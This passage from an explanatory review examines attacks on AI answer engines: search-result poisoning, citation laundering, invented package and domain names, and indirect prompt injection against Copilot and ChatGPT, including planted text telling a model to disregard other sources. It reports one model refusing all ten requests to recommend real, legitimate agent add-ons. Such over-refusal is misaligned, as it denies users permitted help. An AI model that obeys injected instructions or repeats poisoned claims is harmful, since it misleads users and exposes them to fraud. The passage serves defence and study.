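Schuster and colleagues found almost the opposite about repetition. When they showed a social media user's table twice and a government table once, all 13 models switched to the social media version, although the second copy added no information. Attributing the two copies to different users had about the same effect. When both users were named above a single table, the models stayed with the government version. In this experiment, the models responded mainly to repeated text, with little effect from the number of sources. Telling the models to judge credibility and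 ignore repetition helped, but usually not enough to restore their original preference for the government table. Extra training combined with a prompt about credibility removed up to 79.2% of the repetition effect in one small model.

The set-ups differ enough to explain some of this. Schuster and colleagues used older open models that had to choose between two or three tables, while Gemini 3 Flash had ten search results and could search again. But the SearchGEO repetition test covered only one model, so its result may not hold for others. The test also compared identical copies with pages that differed in both wording and apparent publisher, so it didn't separate the effects of the two. A claim repeated in new words on one site might work nearly as well as the same claim on three sites.

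### Telling the model to be careful

The simplest defence is a warning in the developer's instructions. Chen and colleagues based one on the guidelines of OWASP, a non-profit that publishes software security advice. In it, they ranked types of evidence and told the model to require two or three independent sources before accepting a claim and to treat all web content as potentially hostile.

With the warning, the overall attack success rate fell from 31.4% to 24.6% for Gemini 3 Flash, from 20.1% to 12.9% for DeepSeek V4 Flash and from 17.4% to 6.1% for MiniMax M2.7. On Gemini 3 Flash, the warning stopped all the hidden-text attacks and cut the success rate of synthetic consensus from 72.7% to 54.5%. It did not reduce the success rate of the citation chain, which rose from 65.9% to 68.2%, a difference of one case. This isn't very surprising, because an attacker who supplies three apparently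 independent pages has met the requirement.

The software around a model can also make it more vulnerable to forged authority. When Chen and colleagues ran the three models inside OpenClaw, an open-source agent framework, forged authority became less effective against two of them, but its success rate against Gemini 3 Flash rose from 27.3% to 59.1%. They did not identify which part of the framework was responsible.

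Claude Sonnet 4.6 resisted every attack without being warned. Its responses often described the planted pages as apparently coordinated and relied on the other pages instead. GPT-5.4-mini did nearly as well but rarely searched more than once, which suggests that it relied mainly on what it had learned in training. The difference was clearer in a smaller test, in which the researchers asked both models to recommend add-ons, called skills, for OpenClaw in ten scenarios.

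In ten tests with unmanipulated search results, Claude never gave a useful answer, and in eight it rejected OpenClaw or its skills, which are real. GPT-5.4-mini answered all ten sensibly. After the researchers planted a synthetic consensus for an invented skill, Claude again refused all ten, while GPT-5.4-mini recommended the skill every time and supplied the command to install it. Claude was not overly suspicious in 11 other unmanipulated tests involving another agent framework and ordinary developer tools, so the problem may be narrow. But an attack success rate of 0% can come partly from refusing too much, so a defence needs testing on legitimate products as well as fake ones.

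*Evaluating Deep-Search Agents under Hierarchical Web Evidence Poisoning* (Bi, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested ten models on 120 shopping questions. The models searched a collection of 72,039 real pages and 770 false ones promoting invented brands. The same false claim came in three forms: a bare assertion, a claim worked into an ordinary guide or review, and a claim backed by apparent certifications, reports and user feedback. The rates below cover only cases in which the model encountered a planted page about the brand, and they count a weak recommendation such as "worth considering" as being fooled.

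| Model | Bare claim | Guide or review | Apparent backing | Apparent backing, with warning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 29.7% | 38.6% | 51.6% | 33.3% |
| GPT-5.6-sol | 33.3% | 47.6% | 46.8% | 42.9% |
| Kimi K3 | 37.5% | 32.3% | 35.9% | 18.8% |
| Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | 59.7% | 59.3% | 69.4% | 60.3% |

The near-perfect scores of two models in SearchGEO don't show that their developers have solved the problem. The tests use different questions and planted pages, so the gap between Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Claude Opus 4.8 is weak evidence of which is safer. More elaborate evidence worked better on average, though not against every model.

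The warning led models to search for independent evidence about the brand and open a new, honest page in 17% of cases, up from about 2%. They did this equally often for all three forms of the claim, but recommended the fake brand more often when the claim had apparent backing (38.6%) than when it was bare (28.6%). The warning also added 1.8 searches or page visits per question, increased the amount of text processed by about a quarter, and made all ten models' answers slightly less useful.

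Bi and colleagues let two models reason at length before answering, and this helped both. Without the warning, the rate fell from 47.8% to 38.1% for Kimi K3 and from 50.3% to 34.2% for Qwen3.8-27B.

### Pages that anyone can edit

In all these tests, the researchers put the false pages where the models would look. A real attacker can avoid much of that work by adding text to a page that search engines already favour. *One Polluted Page Is Enough* explains that search engines return forum threads because of the site's reputation, even though anyone can add to them.

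*Deep-Research Agents Can Be Poisoned via User-Generated Content* (Zhang, Triedman and Shmatikov, 2026) examines agents that write long reports from many searches. Outsiders can't predict these searches, which should make the agents harder to target, but different searches on one topic keep returning the same few pages, especially where people want first-hand advice. For example, a single popular thread about cancelling a subscription is relevant however the user words the question.

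The researchers ran 176 questions on 11 topics through three open systems, STORM, Co-STORM and OmniThink. Between 17% and 23% of the addresses retrieved were on sites that host user-generated content, mostly Reddit. To find the pages worth attacking, they calculated each one's recurrence:

Recurrence of a page = questions for which the agent retrieves it ÷ all questions on the topic

If eight of ten differently worded questions about the heater lead to the same forum thread, its recurrence is 0.8. OmniThink retrieved one YouTube video for all 11 questions in a product-comparison group, a recurrence of 1. The score measures only how widely an edit would travel. The agent may still ignore the added text, so the chance of success is a product:

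P(report mentions the target) = P(agent receives the text) × P(mention, given that it receives the text)

In their WARP attack, Zhang and colleagues intercepted the search results and added about 13 words promoting an invented product or service to the summary of the most frequently retrieved editable page. They changed nothing on the live web.

| Outcome | Co-STORM | STORM | OmniThink |
|---|---|---|---|
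| Agent received the added text | 60.6% | 76.2% | 57.4% |
| Report cited the altered page | 60.6% | 55.2% | 34.4% |
| Report mentioned the target | 30.7% | 37.1% | 21.7% |
| Report mentioned the target, given that the agent received the text | 50.6% | 48.6% | 37.8% |

Only the last row is conditional on retrieval. The paper's detailed results show that its range, 38% to 51%, is the share of exposed reports that mention the target, although the abstract describes it as the share of reports that cite the attacker's text. Across all reports, 22% to 37% mention the target.

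Thirteen words are about half the length of a typical search summary, so they stand out despite being few. Zhang and colleagues therefore also added about 130 words to the end of complete Reddit threads, altering three pages per topic. The added text made up at most 4% of what the agents retrieved, but the target was mentioned in 30% to 53% of the reports exposed to it and in 18% to 31% of all reports.

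After an early version of the paper appeared, moderators of a forum about medical supplements recognised that they were already facing such attempts. The researchers then tried 460 questions about supplements on Co-STORM. The added text reached the agent in 21.5% of cases, and 10.0% of the reports mentioned a compound that doesn't exist. When the text did reach the agent, 46.5% of the reports mentioned the compound, close to the earlier result. The overall rate was therefore lower mainly because the more varied questions seldom led to an altered page.

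Several things could make the attack harder in practice. GPT-4o-mini, a small model from 2024, wrote the reports, and newer models may be harder to mislead. The researchers chose their target pages from the agents' own search logs, while an outsider would have to guess from ordinary searches. They also didn't test how long such comments survive moderation. They didn't attack any commercial products, because that would have meant posting false content online, but they did check what two of them cite. User-generated pages made up 12.1% of citations from Gemini Deep Research but only three of 748 from OpenAI Deep Research, so commercial systems probably vary widely in their exposure.

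### Filters and blocking

Zhang and colleagues tried to detect the added text by its perplexity, a measure of how improbable a passage is according to a language model. This method catches older attacks that rely on strings of near-gibberish. But the text planted in this attack was more fluent than the genuine comments around it, so filtering out high-perplexity passages would have removed real users' comments and kept the advertisement.

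The researchers also compared each poisoned report with a clean report on the same question. The two were more alike than clean reports on different questions within the same topic, and the researchers conclude that filtering the output doesn't work. This is a poor test because two reports on the same question should resemble each other anyway. A better baseline would be two clean reports on the same question. A more basic problem with the defence is that a company under attack has no clean report to compare with.

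Another model could screen each retrieved passage for signs of manipulation. Zhang and colleagues estimated that screening only user-generated pages would add 7% to 11% to the number of model calls, and that screening everything would add 33% to 61%. They did not measure how many planted passages the screening would catch.

Excluding user-generated sites stops the attack on those sites. Zhang and colleagues blocked eight of them in Co-STORM, which reduced the average number of pages retrieved per question from 12.5 to 10.2. A model's rating of the reports barely changed, from 4.30 to 4.26 out of 5, and a measure of source variety fell from 0.604 to 0.585. They say that blocking degrades the reports, but these numbers don't support so strong a claim. They may still be right, because the rating mainly reflects how well the model writes and would hardly change if the reports lost first-hand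 experience. For example, owners of a faulty heater might describe it overheating on a forum long before any agency announces a recall.

A blocklist also misses editable pages on sites it does not include and false pages on the attacker's own websites, which can pose as institutes, news outlets or independent reviewers.

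## How false claims get credited to trusted or invented sources

When an AI answer repeats a false claim from an attacker's own website, the citation usually leads back to that site, so a user who opens the link can see who published the claim. The claim would look more credible if the answer credited it to a government agency instead. Models make this kind of mistake on their own, and attackers can encourage it.

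### Why models cite the wrong source

Post-rationalisation, where a model answers from memory and then cites a page that agrees, does readers little harm. Citing a source that neither supports the claim nor produced it does more. For example, if a forum post falsely says that a heater recall has ended, the model may credit this to the safety agency's notice, and the reader will think the claim is official.

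Finding the right source is hard even when a model has nothing else to do. Choi, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *ATTRICITE*, hid the citation in passages from computer science papers and had models search a database for the paper the author had cited. A model can fail because its searches never turn up the paper, or because it picks another one:

Accuracy = share of cases where the search finds the paper × share of those where the model picks it

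The best model they tested was right 72.0% of the time, and GPT-5.4-mini 63.7%. Some citations counted as wrong may be to papers that would have served equally well. Better search directly improves only the first factor, and a model given the right document can still cite the one next to it.

Input features unrelated to evidence can make one citation marker more likely than another, as Khan and Bhuyan showed with copied words. *CiteShade*, by a different Guo (2026), examined three other influences, using small open models that answered from three numbered sources.

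A source's position can affect how often a model cites it. The main test model cited the second source in 25% of its answers, the third in 20% and the first in only 6%. The positions may have held different kinds of document, which could explain part of the gap, but rotating the order also changed which documents the model cited.

Labels also affect which sources a model cites. When Guo swapped the labels, the model cited the label "S1" in 20% of answers and the document that had originally carried it in 10%. This evidence is weak, because every rate in the test is a multiple of 10%, which suggests only about ten questions. Guo also mentions work by Abolghasemi and colleagues in which information about a document's author shifted citations by several percentage points.

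The third influence is a citation marker inside a source's text, which the model may repeat. Google's Gemma-4-E4B cited a particular source in 25% of answers when a neighbouring page made a false claim without a marker, and in 76% when that page also contained the source's marker.

### Laundering a false claim

In citation laundering, an attacker uses these habits to get a planted falsehood credited to a trusted source that does not support it. In Guo's setup, the attacker controls one of the retrieved sources, such as a web page or an uploaded document, and can write anything in it. The attacker cannot change the question, the model, the developer's instructions or the other sources, at least one of which still supports the right answer. The trusted source is a genuine document on the subject that a careful reader would consult.

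The attack has to meet three conditions:

- **Retrieval:** the search returns the attacker's source.
- **Generation:** the model adopts the false answer, although other sources contradict it.
- **Citation:** the model attaches the trusted source's marker to the false answer.

The chance of success is therefore a product:

P(laundering) = P(retrieval) × P(false answer, given retrieval) × P(trusted source cited, given the false answer)

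Suppose a recall covers heaters made in 2023 and 2024, and a seller has a warehouse of the 2024 heaters. A user asks an answer engine which years are affected. The engine retrieves the manufacturer's statement, the safety agency's notice and a buying guide that the seller wrote. The first two list both years. In the guide, the seller claims that only 2023 heaters are affected and cites the agency's notice as confirmation.

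The guide answers the question most directly, so the model repeats its version. The model then cites the agency's notice, because the guide mentions it and it is in the position the model tends to cite. The user reads that the recall covers only heaters made in 2023, followed by a small number that links to the agency.

Hovering over the citation number shows a real government address, and clicking it opens a real notice about the right heater. Only a user who reads as far as the production years will find the error. The answer never mentions the seller's guide, so users have no reason to ask who wrote it.

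### Which condition is hardest

In Guo's retrieval tests, planted passages written by a language model appeared in the top five results 97% of the time, though the collection held only about 500 documents. In the main experiments, the models received three fixed sources, with no retrieval step.

Getting the main test model to repeat a false answer was also fairly easy. When a plausible passage stated the false answer as fact, the model repeated it for 55% of questions. But only 1% of answers both repeated it and cited the trusted source. Text that gets a model to repeat a false claim does not by itself make the model cite a source other than that text. Even when directly instructed to cite the trusted source, this model did so in only 35% of its answers.

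The full attack therefore adds a statement linking the false answer to the trusted source's marker, and relies on that source being in second place. It contains no instructions to the model. The table shows results on 100 questions for this attack and for a cruder version that does include instructions. "Laundered" means the answer contained the falsehood and cited the trusted source.

| Model | Cited the trusted source, no attack | False answer, no instructions | Laundered, no instructions | Laundered, with instructions |
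|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-3B (main test model) | 25% | 68% | 13% | 13% |
| Qwen2-VL-2B | 1% | 48% | 0% | 1% |
| Qwen3-4B | 65% | 91% | 30% | 32% |
| Qwen3-8B | 60% | 80% | 9% | 47% |
| Phi-4-mini | 41% | 88% | 27% | 41% |
| Gemma-4-E4B | 36% | 85% | 64% | 84% |

On the main test model, the attack raised the rate of false answers from 1% to 68%, but only 13% of answers credited the false claim to a trusted or invented source. When Guo removed each source in turn, the attacker's text was the strongest influence in just 5 of those 13 answers.

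The attack may not have steered this model's citations, because the model cited the trusted source in 25% of answers both with and without the attack. By chance alone, false answers and citations to that source would have coincided in about 17% of answers, more than the 13% observed. The attack seems to have changed the answer and left in place a citation the model would have made anyway. Either way, the reader sees a false answer credited to a trusted source. The attack did steer Gemma-4-E4B's citations to the trusted source, which rose from 36% to 69%.

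Guo concludes that the models that cite most readily are the most exposed. The table supports this only in part. Answers from a model that almost never cites can rarely be laundered, but Gemma-4-E4B was by far the most exposed, though it was not the model that cited the trusted source most readily. Qwen3-8B cited that source often, yet its answers were rarely laundered. Changing the prompt for a single model gives better evidence. When Guo asked the main test model for a citation after every claim, the version with instructions laundered 29% of answers, up from 13%. Developers who require heavy citation to make answers easier to check may be giving attackers more citation markers to redirect.

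The models tested were small open ones, and the main one answered only 46% of the questions correctly before any attack. A rate of 13% represents 13 answers. The scoring looks for matching text, so an answer that denies the falsehood can count as repeating it. On a second set of questions, the scoring classed up to 13% of unattacked answers as laundered. The attack also needs the trusted source to appear in a favourable position. Guo's attacker cannot arrange this directly, but Guo suggests that attackers could influence the order indirectly, for instance by choosing which document to target. The experiments show that laundering is possible without instructions, but they give little idea of how often it would work on a commercial answer engine.

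### Invented names that attackers can register

Laundering exploits the reputation of a real source. An attacker can also register a web address that a model has invented, so that the link works. *Investigating Security Implications of Automatically Generated Code on the Software Supply Chain* (2025) describes the same problem in AI-written code that fetches components from invented GitHub accounts.

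The method works only if attackers can predict what models will invent. The best measurements concern software packages, bundles of reusable code that developers install by name from a public registry. Registering a package name that models tend to make up is called slopsquatting. *PackMonitor* (2026) summarises an earlier study of 16 models in which 19.7% of recommended packages did not exist. Between them, the models invented 205,474 different names.

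Churilov (2026), in *The Range Shrinks, the Threat Remains*, asked five newer models the same questions in April 2026 and checked the package names in their answers against the live registries in November. Invented names made up 3.6% to 5.0% of package mentions, about the same as for the better commercial models of 2024. All five models had 104 invented names in common, which were fewer than 5% of the 2,282 different invented names but 42% of the mentions of invented names. An attacker who registers a few of these 104 names could reach users of several companies' models at once.

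These rates would leave out any malicious package already registered under a name the model made up, because Churilov counted a name as invented only if no such package existed when the model produced it. *Names Can Hurt* (2026) found that half of the names invented by small models running on users' own computers already existed on PyPI, the Python registry, as low-quality squats or lookalikes.

Models are less reliable with names too recent for their training data. In *Beware of Agentic Botnets*, Spira, Cohen and colleagues (2026) gave six models only the name of a GitHub project and asked for the command to download it. The models named the wrong owner 92.4% of the time for projects that had recently become popular, compared with 0.9% for famous older ones. *Skills That Don't Exist* (2026) examines invented names for the add-on skills that AI agents install. It reports that some of these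 names recurred in up to 7.8 of 10 attempts, and that 500 names would cover 57% of the cases in its repetition test.

Ordinary users are more likely to encounter invented web addresses. Apostol's *Vulnerable AI Delivers Phishing Links for Query Prompts* reports an early test in which the security company Netcraft asked a model where to log in to 50 brands. Of the 131 addresses the model gave, 34% were wrong, and 29% led to domains that were unregistered, parked or inactive. According to TechRadar's *ChatGPT and other AI tools could be putting users at risk*, smaller brands were more exposed because they appear less often in training data.

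*Phantom Squatting*, published in June 2026 by Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, is a much larger study. The team sent 685,339 prompts about 913 brands to two small models from 2025 and collected 2.1 million web addresses. About 37% led nowhere, and Unit 42 says these contained roughly 250,000 domains that anyone could register.

That total is hard to reconcile with the team's breakdown. Only about 87,600 of the dead addresses were on nonexistent domains. The rest were invented pages or subdomains on existing domains, which an outsider can't register. Unless the breakdown is wrong, the number of available domains must be below 90,000. The prompts also exploited known weaknesses, such as models' tendency to accept a false premise, so 37% is not the rate ordinary users would see.

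### Confirmed abuse

Unit 42 kept a watchlist of the invented domains and found criminals using some of them. In March 2026 its models produced a domain resembling a national postal service's online marketplace. Somebody registered it 23 days later and put up a phishing site that collected card details and identity documents. A domain the models produced in February was hosting a copy of a postal service's site 51 days later and offering visitors a malicious Android app.

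The phishing and malware are real, but AI's role is less certain. Unit 42 argues that the attacker in the first case found the domain through a language model's predictions, because the phishing kit contained files from an AI coding assistant. According to the logs, the assistant helped build the site, but that doesn't establish that it chose the name. Phishers have long combined a brand with a word such as "login" or "app", so a very long list of plausible names will match some of theirs by coincidence. Criminals had controlled one domain on the list for 11 months before Unit 42's models produced it. None of the cases includes a victim whom a chatbot sent to the site. TechRadar mentions a case in which Perplexity recommended a fake Wells Fargo site, but Perplexity had picked up an existing fake rather than invented an address that an attacker then registered.

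Churilov found that 25 of the 2,282 invented package names, about 1%, had been registered within roughly six months. At least one of these packages contained malware. Churilov did not inspect the contents of most of the others, and some may belong to researchers or defenders reserving the name. At least 23 other names that the models suggested had previously hosted malware, which the registries had since removed.

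Churilov's list of names shared by all five models was public by mistake from April to November 2026, which allowed a test of whether publishing such names encourages abuse. One of the 104 published names gained an owner, compared with 24 of the 2,178 unpublished ones, or about 1% in each group. The comparison could have detected only a large effect.

Invented names can also come from the websites an AI system reads. TechRadar's *Top AI tools including Claude, Codex, and Hermes installed suspicious code*, from August 2026, reports that researchers found references to unclaimed names on 120 domains, in the llms.txt files that websites publish to guide AI systems. An agent that follows such a file is trusting a company's own documentation, which is normally sensible.

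### Countermeasures

Registries can stop people from claiming the most dangerous names. PyPI prohibits certain names and rejects some others that are too close to existing ones. When Churilov sent PyPI the more than 100 Python package names on an earlier version of the shared list, its security team replied that outsiders could register only 41. The JavaScript registry, npm, replaces malicious packages with empty placeholders so that nobody can reuse their names. But anyone with an email address can upload a package to either registry, and neither reviews a newcomer's first upload. Web domains have even less protection, because a brand would have to buy or monitor every plausible variation of its name. Unit 42's watchlist makes monitoring more practical, because defenders can collect the domain names that models invent as easily as attackers can.

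*PackMonitor* checks package names while the model is generating them. Churilov describes training a model to stop producing names that aren't in the registry. Both methods need a trustworthy list of real packages, but an attacker who registers an invented name first may get it onto the list. The training would then teach the model that the malicious package is genuine. *Names Can Hurt* therefore adds a second check for suspicious packages that do exist. With this check and a second model to fall back on, small models produced clean code for 76% of 300 prompts, many designed to provoke invented names, and gave up on most of the rest.

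In Spira and colleagues' tests, the coding assistant Cursor got the right project 93.4% of the time when it searched the web before downloading, compared with 0.9% when it relied on memory. Cursor chose when to search, so the two groups of requests differed in other ways, but those differences alone are unlikely to explain such a large gap. It skipped the search in about a third of cases, and whether it searched depended on the model and on how the user phrased the request. Searching also exposes the assistant to source poisoning, because an attacker who has registered a plausible name can publish pages that recommend it.

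## How injected instructions and shared pages alter what the user sees

Attackers can use indirect prompt injection to change an answer's presentation as well as its content. By hiding text in an email or web page, they can instruct the model to use a firmer tone, add a link, recommend a next step or cite a particular file.

Injected instructions often fail. In the search tests by Chen and colleagues, hidden commands nearly always failed. The best-known successes are demonstrations against commercial products, which show that an attack was possible at the time. They are a poor guide to how often an attack would succeed, because researchers usually publish the attempts that worked and seldom report how many didn't.

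### The wrong bank account

The standard example comes from *Living off Microsoft Copilot*, a talk that Michael Bargury and colleagues at the security company Zenity gave at the Black Hat conference in August 2024. Microsoft 365 Copilot is an assistant that answers employees' questions from their company's email, files and chats. In the demonstration, an employee asked for the bank details of a supplier called TechCorp Solutions. Copilot cited a single file and replied with details the attacker had supplied, for an account at the Geneva branch of the Swiss bank UBS.

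The attacker only had to be able to email the employee and didn't need a password. Torkura (2025) explains in *AI Red Teaming* that Copilot added the emails people received to the documents it searched. The planted email contained the question the employee was likely to ask, followed by the false details, so it matched that question well. It also imitated one of Copilot's own search results and included instructions for the model to use one source, disregard the others and cite only that one.

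The imitation worked because search results reached the model as ordinary text in its input. According to the slides, Copilot sent the reference information shown to users straight to the app, bypassing the model. The model therefore had little basis for distinguishing a real search result from an email that resembled one.

The answer looked internal partly because Copilot runs inside the company's account and mostly searches the company's material, so employees would expect its sources to be colleagues' documents. But Copilot did not distinguish outsiders' messages from colleagues'. One slide shows a real Kris Smith next to an outsider using the same name. The answer also cited what Zenity Labs' *Techniques from Zenity's GenAI Attacks Matrix Incorporated into MITRE ATLAS* calls a "reputable file".

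This attack uses injected instructions to launder citations, a technique Guo later measured on small models. In Zenity's version, the attacker also had to guess roughly what the employee would ask. Bargury acknowledges in the slides that references could expose the attack, then jokes that everyone always checks them. In an experiment by Kim and colleagues, most participants never clicked a source.

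Zenity's account ends with the victim sending money to the attacker, but this was a scenario and no real company lost money.

Microsoft (2026) has since listed several protections in Copilot, including filtering out known injection patterns and separating the user's instructions from outside content. It says that "in multiple cases" it could no longer reproduce behaviours that others had reported, but it doesn't say whether the bank-details attack was among them. The general weakness remained 19 months after the Black Hat talk. In March 2026, the security company Permiso showed that instructions in an email could still influence Copilot's summary of it (The Hacker News, 2026).

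### A false alert under a real summary

Permiso's *ChatGPhish*, published in May 2026, describes a similar attack through web pages. Permiso used a Firefox feature that asks ChatGPT to summarise the page a user is reading. The researchers edited a project's description on GitHub, a site where programmers share code, to include instructions for ChatGPT to follow a fixed two-part layout. ChatGPT wrote a real summary of the project. Below it, in the same format, it added a notice about a new device on the user's account, with a link.

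Models write links and images in Markdown, a simple notation that the ChatGPT website turns into clickable text and pictures. The link worked because the website did the same with Markdown from the summarised page, without showing the user that a stranger had supplied it.

Users could still hover over the link to see where it led, so Permiso also tried a QR code. People scan the code with a phone, which bypasses link checks on their computer. The website also loaded images automatically, so an image on the attacker's server could reveal the reader's IP address, their browser type and the time ChatGPT produced the answer.

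The attack also worked on an ordinary web page that Permiso built, so the cause wasn't specific to GitHub. However, Permiso reported no success rate and did not test whether users believed the alert. Some people would notice that an account warning is slightly out of place below a summary of a code project. Others, having just read a useful summary, would have no particular reason to doubt the next few lines.

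It isn't clear why this worked when Chen's hidden commands almost always failed. Models may be less likely to treat a request for a certain layout as malicious than an order to recommend a product. The two tests also used different systems, so we can't determine the reason by comparing them.

Permiso reported the problem to OpenAI on 29 April 2026 through the disclosure service Bugcrowd. OpenAI replied the next day that it could not reproduce the attack from the details given. Permiso sent a fuller report on 1 May, which was first marked "Not Applicable" and later marked as a duplicate. The duplicate status implies that somebody had already reported the issue. Permiso's timeline runs to 29 May and lists no fix.

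A related attack called WebPromptTrap, which The Hacker News also describes, affected BrowserOS, an open-source browser with a built-in AI agent. Hidden instructions in an article changed the browser's AI summary so that it led users to approve an authorisation request. The trust cue was the suggested next step. The developers fixed the problem in version 0.32.0.

### How sure the answer sounds

Attackers can also use injected instructions to try to make an answer sound more confident. In its description of the ATLAS techniques, Zenity Labs includes instructing a model to adjust its language so that it seems more trustworthy. A model that follows an injected instruction to add a false account alert would probably also follow one to remove a hedge.

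In experiments by Steyvers and colleagues and by Warren and colleagues, readers believed answers more when the wording or an indicator signalled high confidence. This suggests that an attacker who could make a model express false confidence would make its answers more believable. But the researchers chose the wording and indicators themselves, so the experiments did not test how easily an attacker could do this.

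An attacker could change either the wording that expresses confidence, such as "I am sure", or the probability that the model assigns to its answer, and the two need different defences. If software chose the wording to match the model's probability, as Steyvers and colleagues suggest, an instruction to sound certain would have no effect, because the model would no longer choose those words.

Planted evidence could still raise the probability the model assigns to an answer, as invented source names did in the experiment by Schuster and colleagues. If a false page has made the model more confident, displaying that confidence accurately will also mislead the user.

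### Buttons that plant a recommendation

Microsoft's researchers found that ordinary businesses were already trying to influence assistants' later answers. Some websites have a "Summarize with AI" button that opens the visitor's assistant with a request already filled in, which is possible because most major assistants accept a prompt as part of a web address. In the cases Microsoft found, the request also included an instruction to remember the company as a trusted source. Many assistants now have a memory feature that carries such information into later conversations.

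The heater's seller could put a button like this on its buying guide. A visitor clicks it and gets a reasonable summary. Weeks later, the visitor asks the assistant whether the heater is under recall. The assistant may give the seller's denial extra weight because its memory lists the seller as an authority on heater safety, and the answer would contain no sign of the earlier click.

Over 60 days, Microsoft's researchers reviewed links to AI assistants in email traffic and found 50 different prompts of this kind from 31 companies in 14 industries, including health and finance. All 31 companies were real businesses, and one sold security products. Some prompts tried to store whole passages of marketing copy. Free tools made the buttons easy to add, and promoters advertised these tools as a way to increase the chance of being cited in later AI answers.

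These figures count attempts, and Microsoft doesn't report how many succeeded. Because the researchers looked at links in emails, they would have missed buttons that people encountered only on websites. They showed an assistant storing a fictional site as a trusted source, but did not measure whether this changed later recommendations. Their examples of harm, such as a finance chief who signs a contract worth millions on a planted recommendation, are hypothetical. Microsoft adds that the prompts' effectiveness varied between assistants and over time.

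A stored label could matter, because the "verified source" notes in *Authority Bias in Language Models* often overturned correct answers. A remembered endorsement is less direct, since it vouches for a website rather than a particular answer. It might also extend further than the company intended. Microsoft points out that an assistant that trusts a whole site may also trust comments that strangers leave there.

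Microsoft advises users to check where such buttons lead, inspect their assistant's stored memories and delete any they don't recognise. It also suggests asking the assistant to explain a suspicious recommendation and cite references. This advice is weaker because the explanation comes from the system that may be compromised. The two models that Marioriyad and colleagues tested as graders never mentioned the labels that had influenced their choices.

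### Real addresses with false pages

Chatbot companies let users publish conversations and generated pages at the company's own web address. Criminals have found it easier to publish something there and rely on visitors to recognise the domain than to trick a model into misleading anyone.

IT Brew's *With shared AI chats, malware masquerades as help* (2025) describes how attackers disguised shared ChatGPT and Grok conversations as troubleshooting help. A shared chat has the assistant's web address and writing style, so readers see what looks like advice from ChatGPT, although the attacker wrote the prompts and chose which conversation to publish.

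*LLMShare* (Maharaj, 2026), a Push Security report, describes a more elaborate version that was still active in late May 2026. The attacker used ChatGPT's ability to display generated code as a web page. The page looked like a notice from OpenAI that the website was too busy and that users should download the desktop app. It had a real chatgpt.com address, but its button led to a copy of OpenAI's download page on another domain, where the "app" was malware. That domain served automated scanners a virtual reality company's harmless website instead.

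The attackers used paid search ads to bring people to the notice when they searched for "chatgpt" or common misspellings of it. Checking the address before clicking would not have helped, because the address was genuine. Security filters that rate domains fail for the same reason.

Push detected the page at several of its customers, so this was real abuse, though Maharaj doesn't say how many people installed the malware. Push sells protection against such attacks. An alert from Azerbaijan's government computer emergency team, *Malware campaign abusing ChatGPT shared links detected* (2026), describes the same campaign and adds that the Windows file checked whether it was running on a real user's computer or in an analyst's test environment. The alert attributes part of its account to "available information", so it may not be fully independent of earlier reports.

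In June, Fadilpašić (2026) reported in *Experts warn Claude feature hijacked by hackers to launch major malware campaign* that attackers were using shared Claude chats to target software developers. Huntress' *The AI Attack Surface* describes a public Claude Artifact, a page made with Anthropic's assistant, that imitated the download page for Claude's desktop app. People found it through Bing searches.

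Huntress, a security company, reported the Artifact to Anthropic, and it was gone by 22 July. But the outside domain that delivered the malware continued to cause incidents through August, and the attackers could still publish another page leading to it.

TechRadar's *Experts warn this fake Claude install guide can be used* reports an August case that combined a real claude.ai address with a paid Google ad. The page offered a guide to installing Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, and delivered Mac malware. In September, ThreatCluster's *Malicious Use of ChatGPT Links to Distribute NetSupport RAT* (2026) listed another false high-traffic notice on a shared ChatGPT link, this time aimed mainly at Windows users.

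In a case reported in October, attackers used a custom GPT, a version of ChatGPT that a user sets up and names. Keverenge (2026) explains in *A real ChatGPT page is being used to trick people* that they called it "Plus 5.6" to make it sound like an official model. It sent users to a fake security check with instructions to run a Windows command, which could install malware with access to their files, screen, webcam and microphone. According to The News International's *Report reveals fake ChatGPT model hiding malware* (2026), people could reach the custom GPT through a sponsored result for "ChatGPT" that appeared above Google's ordinary results.

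### Remedies and their gaps

These attacks exploit different weaknesses, so no single defence covers them all. The table lists a plausible remedy for each weakness, but vendors have adopted only some of these remedies.

| Weakness | Remedy | What could still get through |
|---|---|---|
| Outside text and the user's request reach the model together | Mark outside text as data and train the model not to obey it | False claims that contain no instructions |
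| Outsiders' messages look like colleagues' messages | Show the sender's organisation beside the citation | Messages from a colleague's hijacked account |
| A summarised page can add live links and images | Remove them or show where they came from | False facts in plain text |
| An answer can imitate an account alert | Show real alerts only outside the answer | Fake alerts, if users don't know the rule |
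| A link can fill in a request to remember something | Show the exact words and ask before saving them | Requests that users approve without reading |
| Strangers' pages have the chatbot company's address | Name the author clearly or use a separate domain | Pages that visitors trust for their appearance |

Separating instructions from data is the most general remedy, and Microsoft lists it among Copilot's protections. But it offers little help against the summary buttons, because the planted request arrives in the box where users type and the system treats it as coming from the user. Asking the user to confirm before saving a memory would address the problem more directly, as long as the user sees the full text and not just a message that the assistant has updated its memory.

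Restricting links and images would have stopped the clickable alert and the QR code in Permiso's test, but not the attack on Copilot, because an account number is ordinary text. The Black Hat slides list a ban on web addresses and images among the controls Copilot already had in August 2024.

Another demonstration in the same talk suggests a way around that ban. Hidden instructions told Copilot to search for a website that resembled a Microsoft administration page, then print a short invitation to open it, followed by a citation marker. The citation could provide the link, so the model didn't have to write a web address. A restriction on links therefore has to cover citations too, for example by showing the destination's domain next to each one.

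The remaining defence is to make the boundary between the product and its generated content obvious. Permiso calls for clearer separation between web content and the assistant's output. A faint border or small icon would probably not be enough. The fake outage notice had buttons above it labelled "Show code" and "Remix with ChatGPT", which correctly indicated that it was generated content, but someone who had never seen a shared page would be unlikely to understand this. A sentence saying that a user, not OpenAI, made the page would be much clearer.

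Moving users' pages to a separate domain would also keep them from appearing under the main site's address, but criminals can exploit the new domain's reputation too. GitHub already hosts its users' websites separately from its main site. Yet Maharaj describes a phishing operation that ran for four years on GitHub's hosting service and on Vercel, a similar service, and compromised more than 500 organisations before anyone documented it publicly.

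## Scams and propaganda campaigns aimed at AI answers

Unlike criminals who put malware behind a shared chatbot page, some scammers and propagandists need the chatbot to give a wrong answer. They try to get one through source poisoning on the live web, where the evidence is messier than in a laboratory. Investigators can often show the false page and the false answer, but they seldom know who planted the page or whether anyone acted on the answer.

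### Fake support numbers

A traveller whose flight has been cancelled may ask an answer engine for the airline's phone number. Fake phone numbers are useful to scammers because they look just like real ones, and once the traveller calls, a scammer can persuade them directly.

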